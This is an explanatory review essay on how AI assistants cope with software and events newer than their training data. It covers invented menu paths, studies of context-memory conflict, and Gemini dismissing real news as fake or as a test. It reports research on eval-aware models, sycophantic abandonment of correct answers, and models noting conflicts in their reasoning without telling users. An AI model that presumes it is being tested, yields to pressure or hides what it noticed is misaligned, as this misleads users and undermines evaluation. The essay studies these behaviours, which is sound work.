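Nobody finished a task with either assistant. SoftAIBot's instructions were clearly more accurate, but the differences in completion weren't statistically significant. With only 16 participants, this is weak evidence that better instructions don't help, and completion tended to be higher with SoftAIBot. The models are also long out of date, so the accuracy figures mean little for today's assistants. The findings about what participants did when the instructions were wrong are more likely to still apply.

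One participant wanted to make a shape move in a zigzag, and ChatGPT directed them to a Zigzag menu option that PowerPoint did not have. The participant searched for it and wondered why they had to find it themselves. Ten of the 16 participants couldn't match invented instructions to anything in the program. Participants were quick to blame themselves for not knowing the software or for wording the question badly. Six reasonably suspected that the assistant had ignored which version they were using. Only three recognised that such assistants don't always give factual information.

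Eight of the 16 participants judged ChatGPT's help with PowerPoint accurate, and 12 judged SoftAIBot's accurate. Khurana and colleagues attribute this misplaced confidence partly to how the answers were presented. Both assistants always produced a fluent, relevant-looking list of steps, which most participants took as a sign of quality. One participant pointed out that a Google search or a forum thread shows where advice comes from, but with these assistants the only way to check the advice was to follow the steps.

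That check doesn't work well for a beginner. A step can fail because the instruction is wrong or because the person carried it out wrongly, and a beginner asking for help doesn't know the software well enough to tell which. Some participants also failed to find menu options that did exist. To them, an option they had overlooked looked the same as one the model had invented.

### "That menu is not there"

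The user's natural next step is to tell the assistant that the menu isn't there. That rules out one path, but a model that can't see the screen still has no information about which items the user can see instead. It can easily apologise and suggest the next most plausible path from the same memory, which the user also has to try.

If the feature exists, trying new paths may eventually work. If it doesn't, no guess will, and the first few failures look the same in both cases. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there is an 80% chance the feature exists, and that if it does, each new path has a 30% chance of being right. After four failed paths, the chance that the feature exists is about 49%, and after eight it is about 19%. Each failure is therefore a reason to doubt that the feature exists, not just that the path was right. A model that only offers more paths doesn't take this into account,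 and the user in the last example, who blames themselves, may not either.

Misra and colleagues measured something close to one round of this loop for code when they showed models the error from a failed test. That helped but left many problems unsolved, and an error message tends to contain more information than a report that a menu is missing. For menus, Khurana and colleagues mention long episodes of trial and error, including a participant who went through several rounds of clarification with ChatGPT and never managed to start the task. This evidence is descriptive and doesn't show how common such loops are or how many rounds they usually last.

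The most detailed complaint, *AI provides inaccurate information about Cursor itself* (2025), is also a single anecdote. A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, wrote in December that the assistant had directed them to Settings and then Models, a path that "doesn't exist as described". They said they lost an hour over eight attempts. The assistant had also told them that version 2.3 came out on 22 December. The user took their own copy, a 2.2 build dated 24 December, as proof that this was wrong.

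People replying on the forum dispute part of this. Version 2.3 did exist, but Cursor was releasing it gradually and this user didn't have it yet, so the assistant could be right about the product but wrong about the user's copy. According to two replies, the path to Models works. In the complaint, the user reports finding more than 50 models under Settings > Models. The assistant's first directions may therefore have been nearly right, and if so, some of the later attempts probably led the user further away.

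## Does the model accept newer evidence when the user supplies it?

A user whose assistant keeps guessing at menus can paste in the release notes or current documentation, which gives the model newer information than its training did. If that information contradicts what the model learned in training, the result is a context-memory conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this from inter-context conflict, in which two documents in the same conversation disagree, and from intra-memory conflict, in which a model's answers from memory vary with the wording of the question. For example, a model has an intra-memory conflict if it answers that `np.float_` has been removed and then writes it a few lines later.

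In-context updating means that a model changes its answer because of something in the context. The model's weights don't change, so they still hold the old information while it writes, and the user has to supply the evidence again in the next conversation.

### A new function and an old habit

NumPy 2.0, released in June 2024, added `np.unique_values`, which returns the distinct values in an array. The older `np.unique` does much the same job. The training data for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ends in October 2023, so the model could not have learned about the new function. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the model a note about the change and the function's documentation, then asked for example code using the function. They also told the model to reason about the documentation before writing the code and to check its work.

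The model made an array of nine numbers with some repeats, called `np.unique` on it, and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`. The new function's name therefore appeared in the output only as a label for the old function's result. The code runs because `np.unique` is still part of NumPy, so a user who looked only at the printed result would have no reason to suspect that the model had used the old function.

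Ashik and colleagues suggest that models fall back on their training data when a new function closely resembles an old one. This is plausible because a model produces code one token at a time. The longer name did not exist when the training data ended, so `np.unique` in that data would nearly always be followed by an opening bracket. The model will write the longer name only if the documentation outweighs that pattern at that point.

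### What documentation and self-checking add

The example comes from Ashik and colleagues, who tested 11 models on 270 changes to eight Python libraries. All the changes appeared in versions released after December 2023, after the models' training data ended. The developers had removed or deprecated a function in favour of a named alternative in 45 cases, changed a function's name, parameters or return type in 128, and added a new function in 97.

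Each model attempted every update with a short note, such as one stating that SciPy had removed `scipy.histogram` and that people should use `numpy.histogram` directly, and again with the same note plus documentation of the function's parameters and use. The researchers then added instructions to reason first and to check the code afterwards. The model had to confirm, for example, that the code contained no removed functions or invented arguments, and rewrite it if anything failed. It checked the code by rereading it, without running it.

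They scored the results in two steps. The adoption rate is the share of answers that made at least some use of the update. GPT-5 mini judged this, and it agreed with human labels 91.4% of the time. The executable rate is the share of those answers that ran without errors in the right version of the library. It excludes answers that ignored the update because their code can still run, as in the `np.unique` example.

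| Prompt | Adoption rate | Executable rate | Adopted the update and ran, as a share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update note | 74.64% | 42.55% | 34% |
| Note and documentation | 92.87% | 66.36% | 58% |
| Note, documentation, reasoning and self-check | about 95% | about 74% | 67% |

The last column adds up the counts behind the published rates. It isn't exactly the product of the other two columns, because those give the three types of change equal weight. Even when given the documentation, the models produced working, up-to-date code for well under two thirds of the requests. The test also doesn't catch code that runs but gives wrong results.

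Modified functions were harder for the model than replaced ones. With documentation, the executable rate was 58% for modified functions and 77% for replaced ones. A modified function often keeps its name, so the model's old way of calling it still looks right.

Adding documentation sometimes made results worse. On modified functions, the executable rate of CodeLlama-13B, an open model from 2023, fell from 42% with the note alone to 14% with the documentation added. GPT-4o mini fell from 78% to 70% on the same functions. Both models adopted the update slightly more often with the documentation, so the extra failures came from using the update incorrectly.

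Reasoning and self-checking together raised the executable rate by about 7.5 percentage points, a relative gain of 11.33%. Most of the gain came from the self-check, but it varied widely between models. On new functions, nearly all of it came from four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The largest of these went from 47% to 79%. On modified functions, almost half came from CodeLlama-13B, which recovered from 14% to 64%. Across all requests, GPT-4o mini, the strongest model in the test, went from 72% to 80%. Asking a model to check its work takes little effort and seems worth doing, but the average gain doesn't reliably predict how much any one model will improve.

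Even with all this help, 976 of the 2,970 attempts failed. GPT-5 mini sorted the failures into types, and its labels matched the researchers' on 45 of the 50 failures they labelled by hand.

The model did not adopt the update in 195 cases. The most common reason was omission, where the model wrote code as if the update were not in the prompt (82 cases). It used only the old function in 16.4% of the 195 cases and mixed old and new calls in 12.3%. For new functions, the model wrote a nonexistent function in place of the documented one in 63% of these failures.

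In the other 781 cases, the model adopted the update, but the code didn't run. Wrong parameters caused 26.6% of these failures, and false assumptions about what the function does caused 16%. GPT-4o mini, for instance, correctly called SciPy's new `cubature` function, which computes integrals, but set its `rule` to `genz-malek`. That rule needs at least two dimensions, and the integral in the code had only one. Almost half of the 781 failures had nothing to do with the update and came mostly from ordinary mistakes such as syntax errors.

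Overall, about 20% of failures came from not accepting the evidence, 42% from accepting it but misusing it, and 38% from unrelated errors. The models mostly accepted the new information and then handled it badly, although the study's title refers to knowledge conflicts. "Conflict" is also a doubtful term for the 97 new functions, since the models had learned nothing that the documentation contradicted.

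The open models have at most 34 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and all 11 models have training data from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a current assistant would do. Documentation probably still helps much more than a bare notice. Cipollone and colleagues found that describing the needed function raised the accuracy of code completions by 10 to 20 points, even in much newer models.

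### Tests on newer models

LibEvoBench supplied information the models were missing, whereas *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) contradicted them. It asked 450 factual questions, such as who directed a particular film, and put one sentence with a false answer before each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed that sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%.

In another version of the test, the model first answered from memory, and the user then wrote that a new source disagreed. Claude followed the new source 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Requests for technical help usually go in this order, because users supply the documentation only after the model has recommended an old menu or function. The result suggests that it's better to paste the documentation into the first message or start a new conversation with it, though nobody has shown that the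 drop in acceptance is as large for software.

Once a model had given an answer, it was also less likely to change it when the subject was well known. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, changed its answer on 84.6% of the most obscure subjects but only 53.8% of the most popular, as measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages. A function that appears in thousands of tutorials resembles a well-known fact, so a model may be less likely to accept a note saying that the function has been removed.

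The quality of the evidence also affects whether a model accepts it. Jeripity Venkata uses this to explain why two older studies seem to disagree. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names inside existing passages, and models kept their own answer about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent, newly written passages, and models followed them about 96% of the time. After a name is swapped, the rest of the passage still describes somebody else, and a model can detect that mismatch. A complete page from the official manual doesn't have this problem.

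All the inserted sentences in Jeripity Venkata's test were false, so a rate of 99% shows how readily a model follows its context, not how good its judgement is. But the rate does show that recent models don't generally refuse to update. The code results are much worse partly because the models were weaker. The task may also matter, because answering a question about a film requires copying one name, while every call in a program has to be consistent with the new information.

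A model can also accept a document without telling the user that it disagrees. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) chose 86 questions in psychology, economics and health that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, a Gemini model and two open-weight models could all answer reliably. When given a plausible document arguing for a wrong answer, the models accepted it in most cases, though GPT-5.4 and Claude did so less often than the others.

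Across these and two older sets of questions, only about a third of the answers mentioned a conflict. Gemini and the open-weight models mentioned it considerably more often in their reasoning, the text a model writes before its answer. Chat apps often hide this reasoning, but someone who pastes in an outdated manual by mistake would want the answer to mention the conflict.

### Traces of the conflict inside the model

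Researchers can also look for a conflict in the numbers a model computes while producing its answer. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from the activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it.

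Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, tested this on three small Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They had each model solve Python problems, then gave it each problem again with a statement that Python had removed a function or operator it had used. The 8-billion-parameter model kept using the function in about 83% of its answers, and the smallest model in 95%. When the statement also named a replacement, the largest model dropped the old function more often, but 14% of its answers contained both the old function and the replacement.

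These statements were invented, and some were hardly believable. A model that keeps using a basic Python operator after reading that the operator no longer exists is right to ignore the user's claim. So the 83% doesn't measure how often a model ignores genuine release notes.

The probes read the activations at the first token of the answer. On code, accuracy reached 100% by layer 12 of the 32 layers in the largest model. On questions about capital cities and Olympic winners, it rose more slowly, from 66% at the first layer to 99% at the last. Bae and colleagues describe the probe as detecting whether an answer relies on memory or on the context. But they built the conflicts from a handful of templates and mixed them with true statements, so a probe could score very well just by recognising what a contradictory prompt looks like.

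A harder test was to train the probe on the questions about capitals and Olympic winners and then apply it to code. At most layers it did no better than a coin toss. In the largest model it did better than chance at layers 18 to 21, peaking at 80.65% at layer 20. The two smaller models had only weaker, scattered peaks. This is decent evidence that the largest model represents something like a conflict between the context and what it learned in training, in a form that isn't tied to one subject, though only in a narrow band of layers.

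Bae and colleagues then tried steering, which means using that signal to change the output. They took the average difference in activations between conflicting and ordinary prompts, kept the part along the probe's direction, and added it to or subtracted it from the activations while the model generated text.

Steering the models towards the supplied statement didn't often work. Of the largest model's code answers that had not followed the statement, steering changed 10.5% on one set of problems and 5.7% on the other. The highest overall success rate in any setting was 23.1%, for the middle-sized model on capital cities. The 12.6% highlighted in the paper's abstract is the largest model's overall rate on code when steered with a probe trained on the questions.

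So even when engineers can detect a conflict, they may not be able to resolve it by adjusting the activations. *Memory vs. Context?* describes a similar difficulty with attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Earlier work identified some heads that favour the context and others that favour memory. Later researchers found that heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly, so adjusting a single head is an unreliable fix.

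### When the model calls the evidence fake

In all these experiments, a model that ignored the new evidence mostly wrote the old answer. Occasionally a model disputes the evidence instead. In the best-known case, Google's Gemini 3 would not accept that the year was 2025 when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it on 17 November 2025, the day before its release, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025).

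Karpathy's own account appears in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review of the model. He showed it news articles, images and Wikipedia entries from 2025, and it replied that they were all fake, accused him of making them with generative AI and listed the "dead giveaways". When he gave it Google Image Search results, it pointed to tiny details in the thumbnails as signs that AI had made the images.

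Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to turn on the Google Search tool. Once he turned it on, the model searched and accepted that he had been right. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model's training data ran only through 2024 and that the model apologised. Karpathy thought he might have had an earlier version with an outdated system prompt, so the released model may have behaved differently.

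The articles Karpathy pasted presumably contained much the same news as the pages the model found for itself. The likely difference is that he controlled only the articles. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model starts with a 1% chance that the year is 2025, and that each article is ten times as likely to look the way it does if it's real as if it's fake. If the articles count as independent evidence, three of them raise the chance to 91%. But if the alternative is that one person forged them all, the second and third articles add nothing to the first, and the chance stays at about 9%. A source outside that person's control will therefore help much more than further articles from them.

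The low starting figure is itself a mistake. People always use a model after its training data ends, so evidence of a later date should be expected in every conversation.

A model doesn't always accept its search results as real, though. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a February 2026 blog post by Jeff Kaufman, describes Gemini 3.0 Pro treating its own search results as part of a hypothetical scenario. Kaufman first asked who leads the Department of War, and the model correctly answered Pete Hegseth. But its reasoning had called the news snippets it found "red flags" because they carried dates from 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term, which it thought suggested "alternate reality or satire".

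Kaufman gives three more examples. When he asked which language models were at the frontier, the reasoning described GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as fictional projections. When he asked about the vice president hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show*, the model concluded that the search results were "almost certainly simulated". When he asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, the reasoning listed a wrong system clock and a special testing mode as possible explanations, but the model finally assumed he wanted a forecast written as if it were news.

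According to Kaufman, the model nearly always arrives at a reasonable answer, so the main problem is wasted time and tokens. This is much milder than Karpathy's problem. But the last example could easily have gone wrong, since a user who asks what has happened doesn't want predictions mixed in.

The Gemini 3 review quotes Alice Blair, a writer on AI, who found the same split between reasoning and answer when she asked the model to edit her nonfiction newsletter. Its reasoning treated the newsletter as fiction set in an imagined November 2025, partly because the text mentioned GPT-5. Nothing in its suggested edits showed this. A model that treats a text as fiction may not check whether its claims are true.

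### Why would a model doubt the date?

The simplest explanation is that the model has no reliable source for the current date. Shankar found that models that have to guess the date tend to pick one near the end of their training data. Karpathy's session fits this explanation because search was off and he suspected an outdated system prompt. It also fits a 2025 thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, in which a user reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date in Google's web app but kept giving May 2024 in AI Studio, the company's site for developers. Someone replied that the app gives the model tools for looking things up.

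But Blair's system prompt did state the date, 18 November 2025, and the model still thought it was in the future. Kaufman's examples are even harder to explain this way. In the one about the vice president, the model noted in its reasoning that the prompt correctly gave the current time as 12 February 2026, and took this as further evidence that it was being tested.

Some experimental evidence suggests that stating the year only partly works. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested which year models treat as the present. They asked for the year directly, and they had models continue phrases such as "In 2024 there", where "was" implies that 2024 is over and "will" implies that it isn't. They then put a target year in the system prompt. One small model, which they had trained to read such prompts, named the right year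 for 94.6% of 351 targets, but its verb tenses matched the target only 1.7% of the time. Across 12 models from three families, the highest match for verb tenses was 53.3%, from a model that named the year correctly every time.

So a model can name the right year and still write as if it were another. This resembles what happened with Gemini, but the comparison has limits. None of these models was Gemini, and the target years ran from 1900 to 2250, so most were far from any date when someone would use the model. For 2029, one of the closer targets, the small model got both the year and the verb tense right. Choosing a verb tense is also very different from dismissing a news article.

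*The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-3B sometimes refused ordinary tasks because of the date in its system prompt. Llama's standard prompt gives the knowledge cutoff as December 2023, directly above today's date. When researchers set today's date to 1941, contradicting the cutoff line, the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by 18.8 points. When they moved the stated cutoff to 1900 but kept 1941 as today's date, the loss disappeared. Four other model families had a similar line and showed no significant loss. The dates were absurd, but the result shows that a model can react to conflicting dates in its prompt, not just to a missing date.

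Blair suggests that training is the cause. After learning to predict text, models go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and the training procedure rewards good results. Many of those tasks are artificial. If Gemini practised on too many of them, it might have learned to assume that any conversation is another exercise. Blair adds that this assumption might have raised Gemini's test scores, in which case nobody at Google would have had a reason to remove it.

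The evidence for this is indirect. *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* reports that Gemini's reasoning, in tests of its behaviour, often described the situation as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means or as a simulation without consequences. This shows that the model readily interprets situations in these ways. But the test situations really were artificial, so the model was right about them. The finding also doesn't show where the habit came from. A better test, which only Google could run, would give the same real news to versions of Gemini saved at different points in training and count how often each one calls it simulated.

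A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* guesses instead that training a model to resist prompt injection might also make it suspicious of true but surprising documents. In prompt injection, attackers hide instructions in a web page or document, and the attack often depends on making the model believe something strange about its situation. The guess is plausible and, if correct, implies a real trade-off, but the commenter gives no evidence beyond the resemblance between these attacks and surprising documents.

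The model's written reasoning points most directly to a suspicion that it is being tested. Kaufman's examples mention this more than once. Blair says that Gemini often put the chance that it was in a simulated environment above 99%, and that during a casual coding task it put the chance that it was being evaluated between 10% and 65%. These numbers come from asking the model, though, and a model's account of its own reasons may not match what produced the answer. They also vary widely across similar questions, which is another reason to be careful with them.

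These explanations are compatible, and the full explanation probably combines them. When a date or name conflicts with the training data, the model can resolve the conflict by assuming a test or a hoax instead of updating its estimate of the year. Training would explain why it makes that assumption so readily. If so, a reliable date helps only if the model doesn't treat it as part of the test, so putting the date in the system prompt isn't a complete remedy.

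The behaviour continued for several months after Gemini 3's release, possibly in later models. Kaufman was still seeing it in February 2026, and he describes it as a problem with Gemini, although he also uses Claude and GPT models at work. In an undated post, *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reports asking a Gemini Pro model to convert a website to another format. The model offered to add supporting links about recent events, but the links did not work. It then wrote that it had assumed 2026 was in the future. Gemini's web app gave the same user several current, high-quality links.

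That post doesn't identify the version of Gemini Pro, and the other users' reports are about Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, so they don't show whether Gemini 4 behaves the same way. A few ordinary conversations with a newer model wouldn't show whether the problem is gone, because Kaufman and Blair found most of the disbelief in the reasoning, while the answers looked normal. In the tests that Luo and colleagues published in November 2026, Gemini still noted conflicts in its reasoning without mentioning them to the user.

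## How much should the user's word count against the model's knowledge?

Gemini 3 gave Karpathy's news articles too little weight when it called them fake. A model that drops a correct answer because the user asks "are you sure?" gives the user's word too much weight. To call either a mistake, we need a standard for how much the user's input should change a model's answer. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence.

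### The missing menu item

Suppose a model has recommended an item in the Settings menu, and the user replies that it isn't there. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the item exists, given that report:

P(exists | report) = P(report | exists) × P(exists) / P(report)

The vertical bar means "given". P(exists) is the prior, the probability the model should assign to the item existing before the user says anything. P(report) is the overall chance of getting such a report, whether or not the item exists.

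The numbers in this example are made up. From its training, the model is 90% sure that the item existed at its knowledge cutoff. There is a 30% chance that the developers have removed it since, so the prior that it exists now should be 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. If the item exists, perhaps 10% of users would report it missing because they overlooked it or opened the wrong page. If it doesn't exist, perhaps 95% would report it missing, and the rest would mistake some other item for it. The chance that the item exists and the user reports it missing is 0.63 × 0.10 = 0.063, and the chance that it doesn't exist and the user reports it missing is 0.37 × 0.95 = 0.352. Given the user's report, the chance that the item exists is therefore 0.063 out of 0.415, or about 15%.

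If the user instead sends a screenshot of the whole page, the model can look for the item itself. An existing item would then seem missing perhaps 1% of the time, and the same calculation gives about 2%.

| Evidence from the user | Starting from 90% | Starting from 63% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 63% |
| "It isn't there" | 49% | 15% |
| Full screenshot without the item | 9% | 2% |

The middle column omits the chance that the developers removed the item after the cutoff. A model that also omits it will remain uncertain after a user's report that should have nearly settled the question.

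The conclusion doesn't depend much on the 10%. With a prior of 63%, people would have to overlook an existing item about 56% of the time for it to remain more likely than not that the item exists after a user reports it missing.

A strong enough prior can still outweigh the report. If a user says their copy of Python has no plus operator, and the model starts out 99.99% sure that it has one, a report of the same quality leaves the model more than 99.9% sure. The user has probably misread something, and the model should try to find out what.

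### What a guess about the cause is worth

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence separately from the prior. It is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For the claim that the item is missing, the user's report has a ratio of 0.95 / 0.10, or 9.5, and the screenshot has a ratio of 95. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

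Now suppose the user adds that last night's update removed the item, an explanation the model had considered 10% likely. People tend to blame the latest update for anything that goes wrong. If they blame it in 60% of the cases where it is at fault and 40% of the cases where it isn't, they are only 1.5 times as likely to blame it when it is at fault. The user's claim therefore raises the odds from 1:9 to 1.5:9, which takes the probability from 10% to about 14%.

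The same user may have better evidence than their guess suggests. Suppose they remember using the item yesterday evening. That observation might be eight times as likely if the update is to blame as if it is not, which would raise the chance that the update is to blame from 10% to 47%. So before discounting a user's explanation, a model should check whether it is based on something they observed.

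### How honest reports mislead

The 10% in the example covers several different mistakes, and a different check exposes each one.

| Source of error | Example | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong machine or environment | The program fails on a server, but the user reads the version number off their laptop | Print the computer's name and the program's location from the window where it fails |
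| Cached page | The browser shows a stored copy of an account page from before the company added a setting | Reload without the stored copy, or open the page in a private window |
| Overlooked item | The item is further down the page or inside a collapsed section | Use the search box in the settings, or send a screenshot of the whole page |
| Paraphrased error | The user writes that Python doesn't support plus, when the message says it can't add a number to a piece of text | Paste the full message |

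A screenshot can reveal an item the user overlooked, but it may not reveal that they are looking at the wrong device, because a clear picture of the wrong device is just as convincing. The 1% in the example is therefore reasonable only if the model has some reason to think the user is looking at the right one.

Asking "are you sure it isn't there?" catches few of these mistakes, because someone who overlooked the item once will probably overlook it again. A second report from the same person looking at the same page adds little to the first, even if the user states it more forcefully.

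It is harder to say how often users make these mistakes. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 misleading support tickets for computer networks, including 72 that report a fault in a network that is working properly. But the researchers made up the tickets to test AI agents, so their numbers don't measure how many real tickets are wrong. A company with years of resolved support cases could estimate this for its own products.

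### How models respond to different sources

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether models give more weight to better-supported claims. They gave two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions. When a model answered correctly, they repeated the question with an added sentence that backed the wrong option another model had found most plausible.

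The question and the wrong answer stayed the same across prompts, but the answer was attributed to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook or several experts who agreed. Models followed credible sources much more often than they followed the user. They also followed an unnamed source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

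In these respects the models behave roughly as Bayes' rule recommends. Shapira and colleagues use the rule only as a standard for judging an update, since in ordinary conversation nobody knows the exact prior or how informative a source is. The models fit this standard less well in one respect, following an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from an unnamed acquaintance, though neither had shown any expertise.

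The most important result for technical help is that a user's claim about a tool's output swayed most of the models nearly as much as real output did. When the model called a lookup tool that returned the wrong answer, that output was among the most persuasive sources. In another version, no tool ran, and the user simply wrote that a tool had returned that answer.

Giving what the user reports nearly as much weight as a direct check mostly helps a chat assistant, because its user can run a command and type in the result. But the assistant will also give that weight to a result the user misread or got by running the command on the wrong machine.

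### Is the model trying to please?

Many researchers think sycophancy is a side effect of training on human ratings, which rewards agreement because people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Shapira and colleagues think this explanation puts too much emphasis on the user. They see factual sycophancy as faulty in-context updating, in which the model treats an unsupported claim as stronger evidence than it is.

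To test whether models agree with users to win their approval, one experiment varied who would see the answer. In one condition, the prompt stated that the user would see the reply and might respond. In the other, it stated that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both conditions, whereas a model seeking approval should have agreed less when the user couldn't see the answer. Separate checks confirmed that the models understood who would see the reply and could act on that when it affected their score in another task.

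This is good evidence against one kind of flattery, in which the model agrees because this particular user is watching. But a model that was rewarded for agreeing during training might still agree out of habit, whoever reads the answer.

A result in the paper's appendix also fits poorly with the updating account. Two small open models received prompts in which the user only wished for an answer, such as "I really want the answer to be" followed by a wrong option. A wish is no evidence about the answer to an exam question. Yet Llama 3.1 8B gave in to wishes 57.7% of the time, about as often as to stated beliefs or doubts (57.4%), and Qwen2.5 7B gave in to wishes more often (73.6% against 51.3%). So at least in small models, some of the user's influence doesn't come from the model treating the user's statement as evidence.

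### Removing a thousand weights

Shapira and colleagues then looked for the parts of those two small models that produce sycophancy. For each weight, they estimated how much less likely the model's sycophantic answers would become if that weight were zero. Out of several billion weights, they left alone those that mattered most for ordinary answers and set 1,000 of the rest to zero. They chose these 1,000 without using any examples of a model learning from an expert or a document.

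After pruning, Llama gave in to the user 37.5% of the time on new questions with the same kinds of prompts, down from 57.4%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same parts of the model had no effect. General abilities such as reading comprehension and coding stayed about the same. But the pruned models also accepted fewer claims from reliable sources, including true claims that would have corrected a mistake.

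The researchers measured these effects in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a model gives to an answer. If a model followed Bayes' rule, a claim would change the log-odds by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the model assigned to it. The averages for Llama can therefore be converted to likelihood ratios and compared with the ratio a claim warrants.

| Claim | Ratio before pruning | Ratio after pruning |
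|---|---|---|
| User backs a wrong answer | 268 | 38 |
| Reliable source backs the right answer | 464 | 17 |

If someone answers 60% of four-option questions correctly and their mistakes are spread evenly, their answer should carry a likelihood ratio of 4.5. For a source that is right 90% of the time, the ratio should be 27. Both the user and the source had far more influence than this on the original Llama. Pruning brought both closer to the right level, but it reduced the reliable source's influence more than the user's, when it should have done the opposite. In Qwen, pruning reduced the influence of the user's false claims by 42% and that of the source's true claims by 25%, measured in log-odds. Pruning can therefore be somewhat selective, but on this evidence not reliably so.

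The researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources and found a third of the 1,000 weights again, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original search with new examples. The two behaviours therefore rely on some of the same weights, but far from all.

### The trade-off between resisting and accepting

A model that resists users' false claims may also resist their true ones if the same mechanism governs its response to both. Shapira and colleagues compared models on questions each model had already answered. Half were questions the model had answered correctly, paired with a false claim, and half were questions it had answered incorrectly, paired with the correct answer.

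| Model | Adopted the user's claim | Adopted a credible source's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 would rank far above Sonnet 5 on a test that counted only how often a model gives in to the user, but such a test would not separate true claims from false ones. Half the claims were true, so Opus 5 can have accepted at most 54% of the true claims from credible sources, and Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the false ones. Accepting a textbook's wrong answer can be reasonable, because the model can't know that this particular textbook is wrong. Sonnet 5's 78% acceptance rate for users' unsupported claims implies that it accepted at least 56% of the false ones, which is harder to defend.

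Neither pattern would help the user with the missing menu item. A model that accepts users' claims as rarely as Opus 5 might ignore a correct report that the item is missing, while one that accepts them as readily as Sonnet 5 might believe both the report and the theory about the update.

Instructions to resist the user didn't separate the two behaviours either. System prompts that warned only about the user's opinions also reduced how often models followed reliable sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated across the frontier models (0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

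Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found the same problem when they trained four small open models. They measured how often a model abandoned a right answer when the user merely suggested a wrong one, and how often it corrected a wrong answer when given a relevant reference note. On one set of fact-checking questions, training Llama 3.1 8B to stand firm cut the rate of abandoned right answers by 33 percentage points, but it also cut the rate of corrected wrong answers by 49 to 54 points.

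Older results are similar. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on examples in which a model resists the user accepted only 27% to 47% of the correct answers that users offered hesitantly.

But the trade-off isn't inevitable. Ma and colleagues also trained models to resist pressure and accept evidence together. On questions about obscure people and works, Llama 3.1 then gave in to pressure 47 points less often and accepted evidence 14 to 20 points more often. Joint training failed on three of four datasets for Qwen3 8B, which already resisted pressure well. Still, the successes show that a model can learn to do both if its training includes examples of each.

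Ma and colleagues also gave four models the same note either as a reference or after the words "I think", as if it were the user's opinion. The note corrected fewer mistakes when worded as an opinion in all four models, by 7 to 15 points on average. Someone who has found the answer in a manual should therefore paste the passage and name the manual, so the model can treat it as a reference rather than the user's opinion.

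### Giving the model room to reconsider

Part of the apparent trade-off may come from how researchers run the tests. Many tests require a single-letter answer, which leaves the model no room to work out whether the user is right. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked four small open models exam questions, replied to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and varied how much the model could write before answering again.

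When challenged, Qwen3 4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones with replies limited to 96 tokens. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%. Its overall accuracy after the challenge fell by 1.3 points with short replies, which is within the margin of error, and rose by 5.7 points with long ones. The longer replies therefore made the model look more sycophantic on a test that counts only abandoned answers, even though its accuracy improved.

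Whether a challenge helps depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If a is its initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, the change in accuracy is:

(1 − a) × c − a × k

For Qwen3 4B with long replies, the change in accuracy is 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, a gain of 5.7 points. The change is positive whenever a is below c / (c + k), which is 76% here. A model with the same c and k that is right more often than that would lose accuracy when users question it.

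Lee challenged every answer, right or wrong, so the challenge itself was no evidence of a mistake, and the gain came from the extra reasoning. Extra reasoning helps with an exam question because the model can often find its error by going through the problem again. It helps much less with a missing menu item, because the model can't work out what is on the user's screen by reasoning. In that case c may be close to zero while k is not, and a bare "are you sure?" will then do more harm than good.

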